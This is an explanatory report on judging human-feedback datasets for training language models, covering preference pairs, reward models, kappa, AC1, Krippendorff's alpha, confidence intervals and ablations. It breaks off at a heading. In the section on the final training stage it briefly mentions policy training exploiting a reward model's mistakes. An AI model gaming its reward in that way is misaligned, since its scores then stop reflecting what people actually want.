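# Inter-rater reliability, corpus descriptions and ablations as evidence for human-feedback datasets

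## What a human-feedback dataset is and what evidence can support it

A human-feedback dataset contains an AI system's outputs and people's judgements of them. Developers use these datasets to train the language models behind chat assistants and to test whether the models answer as people want. Each entry is usually a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person preferred. This report calls the people who supply the labels annotators, though other sources call them raters, labellers or crowdworkers.

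Training on these judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers turned to it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Programs can check some answers automatically, by verifying a sum or running a piece of code. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which introduces a large open dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give writing an engaging story as an example of a task with no such check, because creativity, pace and plot all matter to readers and none has a right answer. Lambert adds a practical reason in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF: people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

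### One record, from prompt to trained assistant

In a hypothetical example, a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and the developer samples two responses from its model. Response A correctly explains in three sentences that the starch in the crumb recrystallises faster at fridge temperatures. Response B is four times as long, has headings, and attributes the staleness to dry air. An annotator who knows no food chemistry finds B more thorough and picks it. The resulting record holds the prompt, the two responses and the label "B".

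*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these demonstrations, and the contractors then compared outputs from the resulting models on 33,000 prompts. To speed up the work, they ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking.

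The pairs train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices, and the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes it as the backbone of reward modelling:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the responses, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the reward model's scores for them, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that an annotator prefers A. P is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A leads by one point, and about 0.88 when A leads by two. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

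Training adjusts the reward model until the choices in the dataset become probable under this formula. Suppose that, early on, the model scores response A at 1 and response B at 0, but the annotator chose B. The formula gives that choice a probability of only 0.27. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.31, compared with 0.31 if the annotator had chosen A. Training therefore raises B's score and lowers A's, which also changes the scores of similar responses. A single record has little effect, but a preference for length shared by many annotators has a considerable effect because thousands of records lead to similar adjustments.

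No annotator takes part in the last stage. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels. The assistant wrote a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation changed the assistant so that high-scoring responses became more likely. A penalty for diverging from the starting model limited how far training could exploit the reward model's mistakes. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on annotators' comparisons. With either approach, an annotator's choice on one subject can influence answers that no annotator has read, including answers on unrelated subjects.

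In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that the procedure assumes that each annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. They accept that these assumptions plausibly hold where one response is clearly better, but doubt them for value-laden matters such as harmfulness or political neutrality. The annotator in the bread example may have had no view about starch, but the form still required an answer.

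### What a label can record

Much depends on that form. Four formats are common, and the bread record would look different in each.

| Format | Question to the annotator | Possible label for the bread record |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which response is better? | B |
| Graded preference | Which is better, and by how much? | B slightly better |
| Rating scale | How good is each response, from 1 to 7? | A: 5, B: 6 |
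| Harm label | Does either response fall into a listed category of harm? | A: no, B: no |

A forced choice between two responses is quick, but it gives the same label whether one is slightly better or much better. Graded preferences record the difference. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with a separate option for pairs in which neither response is valid. The scale has no zero, so annotators cannot declare a tie. Ties still appear in the released data because three to five people labelled each pair, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three scores closest to one another and rounded the result, sometimes to zero. They excluded those ties when they trained their reward models. Lambert points to other projects that collected graded labels but reduced them to A or B before training.

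A rating applies to a single response. In the InstructGPT project, for example, each response got a 1-to-7 score for overall quality. Developers can still build preference pairs from ratings, for instance by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

Harm labels record a specific property of a text rather than its general quality. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers, annotators checked each item against 14 categories of potential harm before giving it an overall safety label. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark, contains graded harm ratings from 100 annotators for each of 150 prompts, many of them borderline. Questions about harm need careful wording. Ouyang and colleagues at first had their contractors mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how customers would use the text, so they switched to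 narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether an output denigrates a protected class.

The same response can also be labeled both preferred and harmful. Preference labels are relative, so a preferred response is not necessarily acceptable. As Lambert observes, all the available responses may be wrong, and one is still chosen. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of a related dataset, reports that annotators judged 45% of the preferred responses in BeaverTails to be harmful.

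### Three questions, put to an invented release

Suppose a company publishes a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs. It reports a kappa of 0.85 between its annotators, and a 6-point improvement on a benchmark (a standard test with a numerical score) for a model trained on the data. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect. Nothing in the announcement looks wrong. Researchers usually read 0.85 as strong, though published agreement for preference data varies widely.

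A human-feedback dataset raises three questions. Would other annotators have given the same labels? Who were the annotators, what did they label, and what instructions did they follow? Did the labels cause the improvement the company claims?

Kappa measures reliability, which is whether other annotators repeating the labelling would produce the same labels. In *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, Artstein (2012) compares a mercury thermometer, whose repeated readings stay within 0.1 °C of one another, with an infrared one, whose readings stay within 0.4 °C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but it could still have a misprinted scale and be wrong by two degrees every time. Validity is correctness against the standard that matters, so a label is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein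 and Poesio (2008) warn that two observers of an event can agree because they share a prejudice, and both be wrong. Similarly, five annotators who know no food chemistry could all pick response B.

Whether 0.85 is good evidence even of reliability depends on how the company obtained it. In *Inter-annotator Agreement*, Artstein (2017) says that a fair test requires annotators to follow written guidelines, work independently and come from a well-defined population, and the test items to represent all the material. If the company's annotators settled difficult cases by discussion, the figure partly reflects that discussion. If the company removed pairs with large disagreements before calculating the figure, it applies only to the remaining pairs. Wang and colleagues openly filtered their data in this way, and they name the filtering among the reasons for their high agreement.

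An overall agreement figure may also hide a weak part of the data. Artstein reports a project in which four annotators rated the coherence of a question-answering character's responses. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.79 over all the responses, but only 0.10, close to the level expected by chance, for the half in which the character evaded the question. The 10,000 pairs could contain a similar subset of near-random labels, perhaps on the contested prompts for which a developer most wants human judgement.

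If the company's instructions told annotators to choose the longer response whenever they were unsure, kappa would rise, because people can follow that rule almost perfectly. To discover the rule, a reader would need a corpus description, which is a published account of the prompts, responses, annotators, instructions and filters. Developers provide this information only patchily. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical survey, lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the things that shift people's judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues note that even the word "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

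In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data when it conflicted with other aims, but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. "Better" therefore means something slightly different in each phase, and nobody could recover that difference from the labels alone. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the project's own contractors and researchers.

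A corpus description would also show how many prompts the 10,000 pairs in the invented release came from and what those prompts were about. If annotators ranked nine responses at a time, each prompt produced 36 pairs, so fewer than 300 prompts could account for the whole release. Those prompts might all be homework questions in English. A hospital that wanted an assistant for patients would then learn little from even a carefully measured kappa.

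The 6-point gain may not come from the new data alone, because the company may also have trained for longer, started from a newer model or tuned its settings. An ablation is an experiment that separates these influences by removing or changing one component and keeping the rest fixed, so that the change in the result measures what that component contributed. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticises papers that combine many changes without such tests, and remarks that sometimes just one of the changes produced the gain. The company could train the same starting model in the same way on an equally large older dataset. If that model gains 5 points, the new data added only one point more than the old, and most of the advertised improvement was available without it. The comparison requires a second training run, and *Troubling Trends* concedes that limits on computing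 power can make ablations impractical.

The labels may still be poor even if the company runs further controls, including one with randomly assigned labels, and finds that the full 6 points depend on its annotators' choices. If whoever scores the benchmark also favours long answers, training on a preference for length will raise the score, and the new assistant will still wrongly explain that bread goes stale because of dry air.

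## Measuring agreement between two annotators

The simplest way to check whether other people would have given the same labels is to have two annotators label the same items separately and count the matches. The share of items they label the same way is the observed agreement, written Po. If they choose the same response in 63 of 100 preference pairs, Po is 0.63.

Annotators can also agree by chance. If both ignored the responses and tossed coins, both coins would land heads a quarter of the time and tails another quarter, so their labels would match on half the pairs. A Po of 0.63 is much closer to this 0.5 than to full agreement, which is 1.

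Chance agreement also varies between labelling forms, so Artstein and Poesio reject raw percentages as a basis for comparing studies. Two annotators clicking at random agree on half the items when the form has two options, on a third when it has three, and on a sixth with the six grades of HelpSteer3-Preference. Uneven use of the options matters even more. If two annotators each call 95% of items safe without reading them, they will match on about 90.5% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

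### Cohen's kappa on a balanced table

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the most widely used correction in 1960. Let Pe stand for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement would exceed chance by 1 − Pe, and the annotators' real agreement exceeds it by Po − Pe. Kappa is the fraction of the possible improvement that the annotators achieved:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is negative when the annotators match less often than chance predicts.

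Cohen estimated Pe from each annotator's own habits. The table below gives invented labels for 100 preference pairs.

| | Annotator 2 chose A | Annotator 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1 chose A** | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| **Annotator 1 chose B** | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| **Total** | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The matches lie on the diagonal, so Po = (32 + 31) / 100 = 0.63. Annotator 1 chose A in 50% of pairs and annotator 2 chose it in 51%. If their choices were independent, both would choose A in 0.50 × 0.51 = 25.5% of pairs and both would choose B in 0.50 × 0.49 = 24.5%. Pe is the sum, 0.50, and kappa is (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26.

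When at least one annotator chooses each of two options equally often, Pe is exactly 0.5 and the formula simplifies to κ = 2Po − 1. Forced-choice preference data usually comes close to this if the developer shuffles which response appears as A. Agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of 0.5, and 90% gives 0.8. If the invented release in the previous section used balanced forced choices, its kappa of 0.85 would mean that two annotators picked the same response in 92.5% of pairs.

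Suppose 26 of the 100 pairs have an obvious winner and both annotators toss coins for the other 74. They would match on the 26 and, on average, on 37 of the others, for a total of 63 matches and a kappa of 0.26. Two annotators who never guess but have firm, different tastes could produce the same table, so kappa alone can't be used to tell guessing from differences in taste.

### Scott's pi

Scott's pi (1955) uses the same formula with a different estimate of Pe. Scott pooled the two annotators' labels and summed the squares of each option's share of the pool. In the example, 101 of the 200 labels are A, so Pe is 0.505² + 0.495², or just over 0.50, and pi is also 0.26.

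The two coefficients diverge when one annotator uses a label much more than the other. Suppose a strict annotator marks 40 of 100 responses unsafe, and a lenient one marks only 10, all of them among the strict annotator's 40. They agree on 70 responses. Cohen's method gives a Pe of 0.58 and a kappa of 0.29, while Scott's gives a Pe of 0.625 and a pi of 0.20. Kappa is higher because Cohen calculated chance agreement from each annotator's own label rates, which reduces the penalty for disagreement caused by the difference in those rates.

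Artstein and Poesio recommend pi, or a coefficient like it, for judging reliability. In most projects a single annotator labels each item in the bulk of the data, so the test on a shared subset has to show what any annotator from the same population would do. Differences in strictness between annotators are then a source of inconsistency. Artstein and Poesio consider kappa useful for deciding how far to trust the labels on which annotators agree, since agreement between a lenient annotator and a strict one is better evidence than agreement between two lenient ones.

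The choice between kappa and pi seldom changes the result much. In an example from AgreeStat's handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, one rater uses a category 55 times out of 100 and the other uses it 40 times, which gives a kappa of 0.51 and a pi of 0.50. Krippendorff's alpha, which the next section covers, uses almost the same estimate of chance agreement as pi.

### When one label is rare

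Harm labels behave very differently from preferences, because most responses are harmless. In a second invented example, two annotators check 1,000 responses.

| | Annotator 2: safe | Annotator 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1: safe** | 940 | 25 | 965 |
| **Annotator 1: unsafe** | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| **Total** | 965 | 35 | 1,000 |

Observed agreement is 0.95. Each annotator marked 96.5% of the responses safe, so Pe is 0.965² + 0.035² = 0.932. Kappa is (0.950 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or 0.26 when calculated with the unrounded Pe. These annotators agree on 95% of items but have the same kappa as the pair who agreed on 63%.

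Two people who each flagged 35 responses at random would agree on about 932 of the 1,000. Judgement could add at most 68 agreements to that, and the real annotators added 18. Kappa therefore depends on how common each label is, which researchers call the prevalence effect, or the kappa paradox when they think kappa is at fault. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for evaluators of differing accuracy and shows the effect becoming evident at a prevalence of about 60%.

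In the next table, the annotators again label 1,000 responses and disagree on 50, so observed agreement is 0.95 in every row. Only the number of responses they both mark unsafe is varied. The third column gives the probability that one annotator marks a response unsafe when the other does. The last column gives Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient.

| Both unsafe | Both safe | Agreement on "unsafe" | Kappa | AC1 |
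|---|---|---|---|---|
| 475 | 475 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 850 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 900 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 940 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 950 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.95 |

Kappa follows the third column closely, and Artstein and Poesio show why. Let δ be the proportion of items that both annotators give the rare label, and ε half the proportion on which they disagree. When the two annotators use the rare label equally often,

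κ = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − (δ + ε))

In the harm example, δ is 0.010 and ε is 0.025. The first fraction, which is the agreement on the rare label, is 0.286. The second, which is tiny whenever that label is rare, is 0.026, so the difference is 0.26. Artstein and Poesio consider the low value justified because reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and when nearly every item belongs to one category, people can agree often without doing so.

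Published work contains starker cases. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, had two annotators check samples from each stage of an automated pipeline. They judged most of the output correct. In subsets where one annotator gave every item the same label, kappa fell as low as 0.000 although observed agreement stayed high. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the reported kappa was 0.00 both times. The second zero can only be a convention. With complete agreement, kappa is 1 unless every item received the same label. In that case Pe is also 1, and kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

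### Gwet's AC1 and the argument about it

The statistician Kilem Gwet regards such results as a defect in kappa. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) assumes that raters guess on only some items and can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. Cohen's Pe treats every label as a possible guess. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* adds that multiplying the two annotators' rates gives a probability of agreement only if their labels are independent, and that competent annotators' labels are not independent.

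AC1 keeps the familiar formula and changes Pe. For two labels, let p be the share of all labels, pooled over both annotators, that fall in one category:

AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Pe = 2p(1 − p)

Gwet calculates chance agreement, Pe, from how often annotators guess and how often a guess produces a match. If either annotator guesses by tossing a fair coin, the two match half the time. Nobody can observe how often guessing happens, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the labels split evenly and approaches 0 when one label dominates. Pe is half of this, or 2p(1 − p). In the harm example p is 0.035, so an estimated 13.5% of responses involve a guess and Pe is 0.068. AC1 is then (0.950 − 0.068) / (1 − 0.068), or about 0.95.

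On the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which many researchers still use, 0.26 counts as "fair" agreement and 0.95 as "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. They devised the bands for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls them inappropriate for AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's. Some researchers apply them to AC1 anyway. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, labels a kappa of 0.565 "moderate" and the AC1 of 0.757 for the same ratings "substantial".

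Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to AC1's formula. If two annotators label independently and use a label at the same rate p, 2p(1 − p) is the probability that they disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As one label becomes more common, chance agreement becomes more likely, yet AC1 rises for a fixed Po. Two annotators who each give the same label to 90% of items must agree on at least 80% of them. Vach and Gerke calculate that at this minimum, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

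In the harm example, if both annotators had flagged 35 responses at random, AC1 would still be about 0.93, only slightly below the real annotators' 0.95. If only annotator 2 stopped reading and clicked "safe" 1,000 times, observed agreement would rise to 0.965 and AC1 to 0.96, while kappa would drop to 0. Gwet's derivation assumes that people choose each label with equal probability when they guess, though he concedes that this may not always hold. A bored annotator looking for rare harms is more likely to guess "safe" every time, and AC1 does not detect that kind of guessing.

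The tests that favour AC1 depend on the benchmark they use. Gwet shows mathematically that AC1 comes closer than its rivals to the "true" reliability when one label dominates. Vach and Gerke reply that this is unsurprising, because he defined the true value within the same model of guessing from which he derived AC1. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compares coefficients on a million two-by-two tables and finds kappa a poor estimator and AC1 a good one. Its benchmark is Holley and Guilford's G, which for two labels equals 2Po − 1 and so does not account for prevalence.

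Gwet's illustration of the paradox also looks less odd when the full data are considered. Two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative and agree on 94.4% of them, yet pi is −0.03. Between them the raters used the negative label seven times, and never for the same person, so the data give no reason to believe that they can recognise a negative case.

Critics of kappa are right that it is unstable when it depends on a handful of rare items. If the annotators in the harm example had agreed that five of their disputed responses were unsafe, kappa would have risen from 0.26 to 0.38. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. Against Gwet, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who reply that high reliability is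 very hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike. A low kappa on such a sample may reflect a weak test rather than poor annotators.

In that case, the developer needs a better sample. Artstein and Poesio cite the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's rule that each category should occur often enough to yield at least five chance agreements. At a rate of 3.5%, both annotators would mark the same response "unsafe" by chance about once in 816 responses, so five such agreements would take about 4,100 responses. The developer could instead add suspected harmful responses to the test, but kappa would then measure agreement on the enriched sample, not on the dataset as a whole.

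For harm labels, where the goal is to find rare cases, kappa is more informative than AC1, and AC1 alone could make inattentive work look excellent. Neither replaces the table of counts, whose four numbers let a reader recompute every coefficient in this section. The irrCAC documentation shows how to do this from a single table with a free R package. The counts also show that, of the 60 responses flagged by at least one annotator, only 10 were flagged by both.

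Developers should also report agreement on each label separately. For "unsafe", this is twice the number of items both annotators labelled "unsafe", divided by the total number of "unsafe" labels they gave, which is 20 / 70, or 0.29. For "safe", it is 1,880 / 1,930, or 0.97. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to inspect these figures alongside the overall coefficient and to choose that coefficient before seeing the results. They also recommend reporting observed agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient.

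The value of the 940 joint "safe" labels depends on how the annotators worked. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects, who rightly leave almost every box empty. Each empty box is informative if the engineer looked for the defect. An agreed "safe" label is just as informative if both annotators read the response. A corpus description can help establish whether they did, but an agreement coefficient cannot.

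### Graded preferences and weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch as complete disagreement. That suits a choice between A and B, but not a graded scale, where two annotators can agree that response A is better but differ on whether it is much better or slightly better. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, gives credit for this kind of partial agreement.

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, names linear and quadratic weights as the most common. With linear weights, credit falls in proportion to the distance between two labels. The quadratic version squares the distance, as in the formula that *PrivDev* (2026), a study of data types in software, applies to the weighted form of AC1:

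w = 1 − ((distance between the two labels) / (largest possible distance))²

On a scale with four equally spaced labels (A much better, A slightly better, B slightly better, B much better), an exact match gets full credit. Quadratic weights give a credit of 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89 when the two labels are one step apart, 0.56 when they are two steps apart and 0 when they are three steps apart. Linear weights give 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The weighted Po is the average credit over all items, and the weighted Pe is the average credit expected by chance. The rest of the kappa formula stays the same.

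Suppose two annotators grade 100 pairs, each using each of four labels 25 times. They match exactly on 60 pairs and differ by one step on the other 40. Quadratic weights give a one-step mismatch 0.89 credit, so the average credit is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.89 = 0.956. By chance, the 16 possible label combinations would be equally common, for an average credit of 0.722. Weighted kappa is therefore (0.956 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) = 0.84, compared with an unweighted kappa of 0.47.

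The table compares three ways the 40 mismatches could be distributed. The last column gives ordinary kappa after reducing the grades to a plain A or B, as some projects do before training.

| The 40 mismatches | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic | Reduced to A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" against "slightly better", same response | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| "A slightly better" against "B slightly better" | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
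| Half as in the row above, half "A much better" against "B much better" | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Unweighted kappa is the same in all three rows, although the annotators in the last row contradict each other far more seriously. Weighted kappa reflects that difference. Quadratic weights penalize small disagreements less and large ones more than linear weights do, so they can raise or lower kappa. In the geospatial study, the largest disagreements were on a dimension where differing ratings were consistently one level apart, and quadratic-weighted kappa there was 0.912, higher than the unweighted figure. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, linear weights gave 0.91 for one set of counts and quadratic weights gave 0.85.

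Spacing the ratings equally causes a problem specific to preference data, as the first two rows of the table show. Both have a weighted kappa of 0.84, but the annotators always agree on the better response in the first row and disagree about it in 40 of 100 pairs in the second. Equal spacing treats the difference between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" the same as the difference between "A slightly better" and "A much better". Only the former changes the label for a reward model trained only on which response was chosen.

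The numbering of the scale can change a weighted kappa. The HelpSteer3-Preference scale skips zero, so −1 and +1 are two points apart while −1 and −2 are one point apart. If those numbers are used as distances, quadratic weights deduct four times as much for reversing the preference from −1 to +1 as for a one-grade difference in strength. If the grades are renumbered from 1 to 6, the two deductions are equal. Reports of a weighted kappa for graded preferences should therefore state the weights and numbering, and also give the unweighted kappa for which response won.

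## Measuring agreement among many annotators, on rating scales and with missing labels

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi compare two people who have labelled the same items. Large projects seldom produce such pairs of annotators. Suppose 1,000 crowdworkers label 10,000 preference pairs, with three workers on each. Each item allows three comparisons between workers, or 30,000 in total, so at most 30,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs of workers have an item in common, and kappa is undefined for the rest.

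The number of labels per item also varies, because annotators skip items or leave the project, and developers collect more labels when the first few conflict. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) works through a typical case in which five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles, with 41 of the 200 possible ratings missing.

Agreement statistics for many annotators ignore who gave which label. They compare the agreement among labels for the same item with the agreement among labels drawn from the whole dataset.

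### Fleiss' kappa

Joseph Fleiss published the simplest of these statistics in 1971. It scores each item by the share of annotator pairs who agree. Five annotators form ten pairs. If they split four to one, the four who agree form six pairs, so the item scores 0.6. A split of three to two scores 0.4, and a unanimous item scores 1. The average over all items replaces Po in the kappa formula, and Pe is the sum of the squared shares of each label, as in Scott's pi.

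Suppose five annotators compare 100 pairs of responses. They are unanimous on 40, split four to one on another 40 and split three to two on the last 20. The average pairwise agreement is 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.72. If annotators choose A and B equally often, Pe is 0.5 and Fleiss' kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44.

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. It also requires the same number of labels on every item, so a developer with missing labels must first delete the incomplete items, which can be most of them. If each of five annotators skips half the items at random, only about 3 items in 100 have all five labels.

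### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of annotators, gaps in the data, and labels that are categories, grades or numbers. It measures disagreement rather than agreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

The observed disagreement, Do, is the average squared distance between labels on the same item. The expected disagreement, De, is the average squared distance between any two labels in the dataset. Alpha is 1 when labels on the same item never differ, 0 when they differ on average as much as any two labels in the dataset, and negative when they differ more.

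The user chooses the distance to suit the labels. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines several distances, three of which matter for human-feedback data.

| Type of label | Squared distance between two labels | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 if they match, 1 if they differ | A or B; categories of harm |
| Ordinal | The square of the gap between their average positions when all the labels are sorted | Grades with an order but no fixed spacing |
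| Interval | The square of the difference between the two numbers | Ratings with equal steps |

The next table applies the interval distance to ten invented ratings of four items on a scale from 1 to 5. Two items have two ratings each, and the other two have three.

| Item | Ratings | Squared differences | Contribution to Do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5, 1 | 16 | 32 |
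| 4 | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

An item's contribution is twice the sum of its squared differences, divided by one less than its number of ratings. The sum is doubled because Krippendorff counts every pair in both orders. For item 2 this gives 2 × 2 / 2 = 2. The division stops items with many labels from dominating, since three labels form three pairs but ten labels form 45. The contributions add up to 36, and dividing by the ten ratings gives a Do of 3.6.

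De is the mean squared difference between all pairs of the ten ratings, regardless of item. There are 45 pairs, and their squared differences add up to 149, so De is 149 / 45 = 3.31. Alpha is 1 − 3.6 / 3.31, or about −0.09. By this measure, agreement is slightly worse than chance.

Without the third item, eight ratings remain. Do falls to 4 / 8 = 0.5 and De to 55 / 28 = 1.96, so alpha is about 0.75. Removing one item with two ratings therefore raises alpha from a level that indicates worthless data to one that many researchers would accept.

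Alpha also depends on the choice of distance. For all ten ratings, it is 0.27 with the nominal distance, 0.02 with the ordinal and −0.09 with the interval, because only the last two count a 5 and a 1 as a larger disagreement than a 5 and a 4. Usually, though, alpha is lowest with the nominal distance. In the newspaper example, most disagreements were one grade apart, and Hayes and Krippendorff report an ordinal alpha of 0.76 but a nominal alpha of 0.48. Two datasets with equally consistent labels could therefore have alphas of 0.76 and 0.48 if these were computed with different distances.

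The term "ordinal" can refer to different distance calculations. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, which documents a free R package, lists an ordinal distance that treats neighbouring grades as equally far apart, which makes it the same as the interval distance. Krippendorff's ordinal distance depends on how often annotators used each grade. Renumbering the grades does not change it, which is an advantage for scales with no zero, like that of HelpSteer3-Preference.

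### What happens to missing labels

Alpha uses every item with at least two labels and drops items with only one, since a single label can't be compared with anything. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested this approach on simulated data with a known level of agreement. With complete data, alpha and Fleiss' kappa were practically identical. After they deleted half the labels at random, alpha stayed within 1% of the true value in all three scenarios, while Fleiss' kappa, calculated only on items with no missing labels, was about 25% too low.

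Annotators do not skip items at random, though. They are more likely to skip prompts that are long, technical or upsetting, and those may well be the ones people disagree on. Alpha then measures agreement on the easier part of the dataset, and the formula does not correct for this. A developer can check for this by reporting how many labels are missing for each type of prompt.

### Confidence intervals

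The four-item example is extreme, but any agreement figure comes from a sample of items, and another sample would have given another figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of samples. For alpha there is no simple formula, so researchers use a method called the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the full dataset:

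1. Draw items at random from the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original. Each item keeps all its labels.
2. Calculate alpha for the new sample, including both Do and De.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

With four items there are only 256 possible draws, so alpha can be calculated for all of them. The third item is absent from 81 draws, and in 64 of those alpha lies between 0.55 and 0.79. In the draws that include it, alpha never exceeds 0.07. The 95% interval runs from −0.80 to 0.74, so the ten ratings give almost no information about how well the annotators agree.

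A well-known teaching example of Krippendorff's has 12 items and an alpha of 0.743. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) shows that alpha rises to 0.857 without the one item to which four annotators gave four different labels. Real test sets are larger, but their alpha can also be sensitive to a single item.

The accuracy of bootstrap intervals for Krippendorff's alpha depends heavily on how the software draws its samples. Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, proposed drawing pairs of labels rather than whole items and keeping De fixed. Drawing pairs separately ignores how labels on the same item are related. In simulations with 100 items, Zapf and colleagues found that the resulting "95%" intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time, and Hughes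 obtained 74% in different tests. When Zapf and colleagues drew whole items instead, the figure was close to 95%, especially with 200 items.

Even then, the bootstrap interval is too narrow for small samples, because drawing from a dozen items produces many duplicates and the new samples vary too little. Hughes recommends a jackknife instead, which leaves out one item at a time and estimates the uncertainty from how much the result changes. For the 12-item example, the jackknife interval is 0.23 to 0.95, compared with 0.46 to 1.00 from a bootstrap with De held fixed. For a set of air-pollution readings with 365 items, the two methods gave almost the same narrow interval.

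Hughes also finds that the usual estimate of alpha is too low when many people label few items. In his simulations, the error reached nearly 10% with 16 items and four annotators, and about 30% with four items and 16 annotators. For a fixed budget, adding items therefore improves a reliability test more than adding annotators does.

For preference data, the bootstrap should resample whole prompts rather than individual pairs. If annotators ranked nine responses to a prompt, the 36 resulting pairs are not independent, because a person who dislikes one response will mark it down in all eight pairs that include it. Resampling pairs from a test on 30 prompts will treat the data as 1,080 independent comparisons and make the interval too narrow.

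Few developers seem to have enough data to measure agreement precisely. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. It concluded that the samples used to calculate agreement tended to be too small to support sound inferences, and that authors often reported a value without interpreting it.

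### The intraclass correlation

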